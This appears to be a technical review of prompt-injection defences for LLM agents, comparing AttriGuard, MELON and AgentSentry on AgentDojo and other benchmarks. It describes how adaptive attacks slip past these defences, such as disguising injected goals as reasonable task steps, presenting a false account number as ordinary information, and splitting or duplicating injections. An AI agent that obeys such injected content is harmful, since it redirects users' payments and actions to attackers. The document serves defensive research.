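Majority voting needs honest sources that agree. A defence can avoid this requirement by comparing the agent's action with what it does when its context is changed. AttriGuard changes all the untrusted content at once, so the defender never has to choose which segments to test.

Deleting all the outside content would stop most useful actions too, so AttriGuard rewrites the content to keep its facts without giving instructions, then checks whether the agent still proposes the same tool call.

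### How AttriGuard tests a tool call

The quantity they want to measure is

$$\log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid \tilde C)$$

where *C̃* is the context with all the outside content weakened. This is joint influence with rewriting in place of deletion. To avoid needing these probabilities, AttriGuard runs the agent once more on the weakened context. If the call disappears, AttriGuard treats this as a sign that its probability has fallen sharply. It tests every tool call, including searches and reads.

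A fresh run might differ from the original for harmless reasons, such as opening files in another order. AttriGuard therefore replays the agent's earlier messages and tool calls word for word, changes only the tool results, and asks the agent for its next step.

A second language model weakens the untrusted content at one of three levels. The first turns code-like structures, such as a payment record, into ordinary sentences. The second also turns commands into descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. The third also removes reasons and prerequisites, such as a claim that the task can't continue without a payment. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, attacks succeeded 12.17% of the time at the first level and never at the other two. The success rate on ordinary tasks was 76.47% at the first level, 70.59% at the second and 67.65%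 at the third. The main experiments used the second level.

AttriGuard then compares the calls. It blocks the original call if the rerun doesn't use the same tool, and allows it if both the tool and the arguments match. If only the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the original call still fits the user's request, given the calls from the rerun. This lets the agent word an email differently without letting it change the recipient. Requiring identical arguments instead lowered ordinary task success from 70.59% to 64.71%.

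When AttriGuard blocks a call, it gives the agent an empty result and a warning, and the agent continues. The agent itself works from the original text. When He and colleagues made it work from the weakened text instead, ordinary task success fell to 61.76%.

### AttriGuard's results

He et al. tested four models on the AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench benchmarks. On AgentDojo, four fixed attack templates had a 0% success rate. The paper reports that ordinary task success fell by about 3% and token use roughly doubled.

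Ordinary task success rose from 57.61% to 67.39% on Gemini-2.5 Flash but fell from 59.78% to 54.35% on Llama-3.3-70B, which lost about 20% on travel tasks that can take up to 18 tool calls. The token count excludes tokens used by the models that rewrite and judge. Total running time roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama.

The 0% doesn't extend to Agent Security Bench, where attacks still succeeded 17% to 52% of the time on average, depending on the model. He and colleagues explain that this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user's own instruction asks for it. That probably accounts for some of the successes, but they don't report how many.

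A harder test gave an attacking model a description of the defence and information about which calls it had blocked. The attacker could revise its injection up to 200 times in each of 61 AgentDojo cases, while AttriGuard used its strongest weakening. The attacker succeeded in four cases on Gemini (6.56%) and six on Llama (9.84%). Allowing 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes. PromptArmor, the defence that cleans every tool result, failed in 29.51% of the same cases on Gemini and 40.98% on Llama.

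In every successful attack on AttriGuard, the injected goal could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task. The attacker could then drop the commands and leave only a mild suggestion, so the weakening had little to remove. These attacks all had the same goal, getting the agent to visit a particular website, so the measured success rate depends heavily on how many of the 61 cases included that goal.

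### MELON hides the request instead

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead hides the user's request, keeps the tool results, and checks whether the agent still makes the same call. If it does, the tool results probably caused the call.

MELON's rerun replaces the user's request with a neutral one, to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it. It leaves out the agent's earlier actions and puts all the tool results into one text. With no user task to finish, the rerun may reach an injected action sooner than the real agent does, so MELON stores the rerun's calls and compares later real calls with them. If a real call is similar enough to a stored one, MELON raises an alarm and ends the whole run. For emails it compares only the recipients, and for payments it compares only the recipient and amount.

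On GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four AgentDojo attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. Task success without an attack fell from 80.41% to 68.04%. Under the strongest attack, the agent completed 32.91% of the user's tasks, partly because stopping an attack also stops the task. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. MELON compares only tool calls, and 48 of these attacks needed only a text reply, such as advice to make an expensive purchase.

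Later papers reran MELON as a baseline, and Zhang and colleagues also reran AttriGuard when they tested AgentSentry. The table gives attack success rates.

| Test | MELON | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: fixed attacks, Gemini-2.5 Flash | 0.26% | 0% |
| He and colleagues: fixed attacks, Llama-3.3-70B | 10.46% | 0% |
| He and colleagues: adaptive attacks, Gemini-2.5 Flash | 81.97% | 6.56% |
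| Zhang and colleagues: fixed attacks, GPT-4o | 0.95% | 4.15% |
| Zhang and colleagues: fixed attacks, Qwen3-Max | 1.67% | 7.26% |
| Zhang and colleagues: long tasks, Qwen3-Max | 33% | 74% |

MELON's low rates in Zhang and colleagues' tests came with a large drop in completed user tasks. On the fixed attacks, agents using MELON completed 30% of user tasks on GPT-4o and 41% on Qwen3-Max, compared with 72% and 75% for AttriGuard. On the long tasks, they completed none.

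AttriGuard did worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests than in its own paper, but the tests used different models and cases. The AttriGuard paper, by He and colleagues, excluded 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, in which the attacker wanted only a text reply or the user had let outside content decide what to do. Zhang and colleagues describe one attack in their tests that sought only a text reply, so some of the AttriGuard failures they recorded may be attacks it was never meant to stop. They also found that AttriGuard intervened in 21–26% of clean tasks, which is harder to explain by the choice of attack cases.

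### Why copies can't hide one another

AttriGuard would weaken both copies of the bank-statement instruction before the agent chose again, so neither copy would be left at full strength to cause the harmful action. If the weakening works, the probability of that action falls from 0.92 to 0.001, as it would for a single injection. The same holds for a split injection, one that needs any two of three segments, and one with two copies of each of two parts. One rerun covers all of these cases, whereas testing every set of up to three segments out of 20 takes 1,350 reruns.

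Copies can still help the attacker if the weakening is unreliable. Suppose the rewriting model has a 5% chance of leaving any given copy at full strength, and its mistakes are independent. With five copies, the chance that at least one keeps its force is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

and one is enough to make the harmful call reappear. For a split injection with two necessary parts, both would have to keep their force, which has a probability of only 0.0025. Identical copies would probably get similar treatment, so the real advantage of repetition may be smaller. An attacker who words each copy differently would come closer to the independent case.

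MELON also avoids masking, but it does so by keeping every copy and every part of an injection in the rerun, so a duplicated or split injection can still produce the call. It can miss an attack that uses the user's request as one of its parts. If the user asks the agent to pay a plumber and an email gives a false account number without asking for payment, the agent has no reason to pay anyone once MELON hides the user's request. The call doesn't reappear in the rerun, so MELON treats the payment to the false account as safe.

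### Paying a bill

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The file lists a car rental for 98.70 and contains a request to transfer that amount to a given account. Zhu and colleagues report that MELON flags this legitimate payment. The other outcomes in the table are predictions based on the designs, not measured results.

| Contents of the file | AttriGuard | MELON | Deleting all outside text |
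|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine bill | Allows the payment | Raises an alarm | Blocks the payment |
| Genuine bill and an injected second transfer | Allows the payment, blocks the transfer | Raises an alarm | Blocks both |
| Bill with the attacker's account number | Allows the payment | Raises an alarm | Blocks the payment |

AttriGuard should handle the first two cases well. The weakened file still contains the amount and the account number, and the user's request still gives the agent a reason to pay. Nothing in the request supports the second transfer, so the agent should no longer make that call.

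AttriGuard fails in the third case because the weakening is designed to preserve facts, so it also preserves a false account number. AttriGuard would therefore allow the payment whether or not a second document repeated the number. Leave-one-out could detect that a single document supplies the number, but it couldn't distinguish a false number from a genuine one. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in AgentSentry. Two of 19 working adaptive attacks got through, and both presented a false recipient as ordinary information.

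MELON raises an alarm in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish the honest bill from the altered one. On GPT-4o, it raised false alarms on nine of 97 clean tasks (9.28%), and in all nine the user had told the agent to follow outside instructions. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms identify real security risks. That is reasonable for a to-do list on a public web page, but a user who can't get a bill paid will probably turn the defence off. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) addresses the wider problem of causal signals making legitimate tool use look like an attack.

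He et al. accept a similar limit by treating complete delegation as outside AttriGuard's scope. If a user asks the agent to complete every item in a file that an attacker can edit, the attacker only has to add an item.

### Earlier reasoning in the rerun

AttriGuard weakens every tool result but leaves the agent's own notes unchanged. The messages it replays word for word can include reasoning, and earlier tool calls can contain the attacker's account number. If the agent wrote at an earlier step that it must make a payment, the rerun includes that sentence and may still produce the malicious payment. CausalArmor's redaction experiment showed that such notes can make an attack succeed even after cleaning.

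Testing every call reduces this risk. In CausalArmor's banking example, the agent looks up a detail before proposing the payment. AttriGuard would test that lookup first, before the poisoned reasoning entered the history. But if it blocks the lookup, the published algorithm still keeps the accompanying reasoning and includes it in the next rerun. He and colleagues don't test how often this lets an injected call survive. In Zhang and colleagues' long tasks, 71 of 96 attacks got past AttriGuard, which is consistent with this problem, but those attacks also used poisoned memory and other methods.

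MELON leaves the agent's earlier actions out of the rerun, which removes the notes but causes a smaller problem. The rerun may repeat a lookup that the real agent has already finished, so the two sets of calls don't match. This mismatch explained ten of the 66 missed attacks.

### AgentSentry and tests with several pieces

AgentSentry combines the two interventions. After a tool result arrives, it compares the agent's next decision under four conditions, pairing either the real request or a neutral one with either the original outside content or a cleaned version. The main alarm is raised only if cleaning the content removes both the pending call under the real request and the call produced under the neutral one. A separate rule checks for trends over three consecutive tool results.

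AgentSentry cleans the content by asking the model to quote any passages meant to control the agent, then removing them. The agent then chooses its action again using the remaining content. Zhang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 949 AgentDojo cases on each of three models, and AgentSentry intervened in 2–5% of clean tasks.

This design can reintroduce masking. If the model quotes only one of two copies and AgentSentry removes only that one, the other copy can still cause the harmful call in the cleaned condition. Both comparisons would then show no change, and the main alarm would not go off. This is an inference from the procedure. Zhang and colleagues also name attacker content outside the cleaned text as a remaining limit.

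AttriGuard, MELON and AgentSentry have no published tests that isolate duplicated injections. All three used AgentDojo, which may put the same text in several places, but their results don't separate those cases.

Split injections have been tested slightly more. Zhang and colleagues' 96 long tasks included 32 in which the attack built up over several sources. AgentSentry let 11 of the 96 attacks through, but the paper gives no separate figure for those 32. In the adaptive test, five working attacks spread fragments over several tool results, and AgentSentry blocked all five. It identified the exact step in only two and was one step off in the other three, because the attack became recognisable only after enough fragments had arrived. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they fit the expectation that cleaning several necessary parts together stops the attack.

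### From an alarm to the segments responsible

An AttriGuard alarm shows that some outside content caused the call, but doesn't identify which. A defence can still block the call, but the injection stays in the context. The agent may then propose the same call again, and each proposal gives the test another chance to miss the attack. The defender also doesn't know which email to clean or which sender to warn the user about.

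Zhang and colleagues measured how much this information helps on 560 office attack cases. The full version of AgentSentry safely completed 92.32% of the user's tasks. A version that raised the same alarms but ended the run instead of cleaning the content completed 55.36%. Attack success was 0% for both. AttriGuard would have a smaller drop in completed tasks, because it blocks one call and lets the agent continue.

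A two-stage defence could run AttriGuard's joint test first and search for the responsible segments only when a call fails it. The search could use a form of delta debugging that weakens the segments left out of each trial instead of deleting them. It would repeat until no remaining set of segments reproduced the harmful call.

With 20 segments and two copies, each search would take at most about ten reruns, so finding both copies would take roughly 20 reruns plus a few checks. A clean task that passed the joint test would need only that one rerun. Weakening also has an advantage over deletion in CausalArmor's banking example, because it would leave the account number in the genuine transaction list available, so the search should return the injection but not the list.

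The search would repeat the joint test's false alarms. If a legitimate call disappears because the rewriting model has damaged a useful document, restoring that document brings the call back, so the search wrongly flags the document as malicious. At the 21–26% intervention rate that Zhang and colleagues measured for AttriGuard, deleting the documents it flags would often harm clean tasks. Asking the user to confirm the call, which He and colleagues suggest as an alternative to blocking, would be safer.

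None of these papers builds this combination. AgentSentry comes closest but works in the opposite order. The model first quotes the suspicious passages, and the test then checks whether removing them changes the action. *ActGuard* (2026) does raise an alarm first, when the user's task didn't make the proposed tool predictable. It then masks pieces of the history one at a time to find the one that made the agent prefer that tool. This second stage could miss two copies of an injection, just as leave-one-out does.
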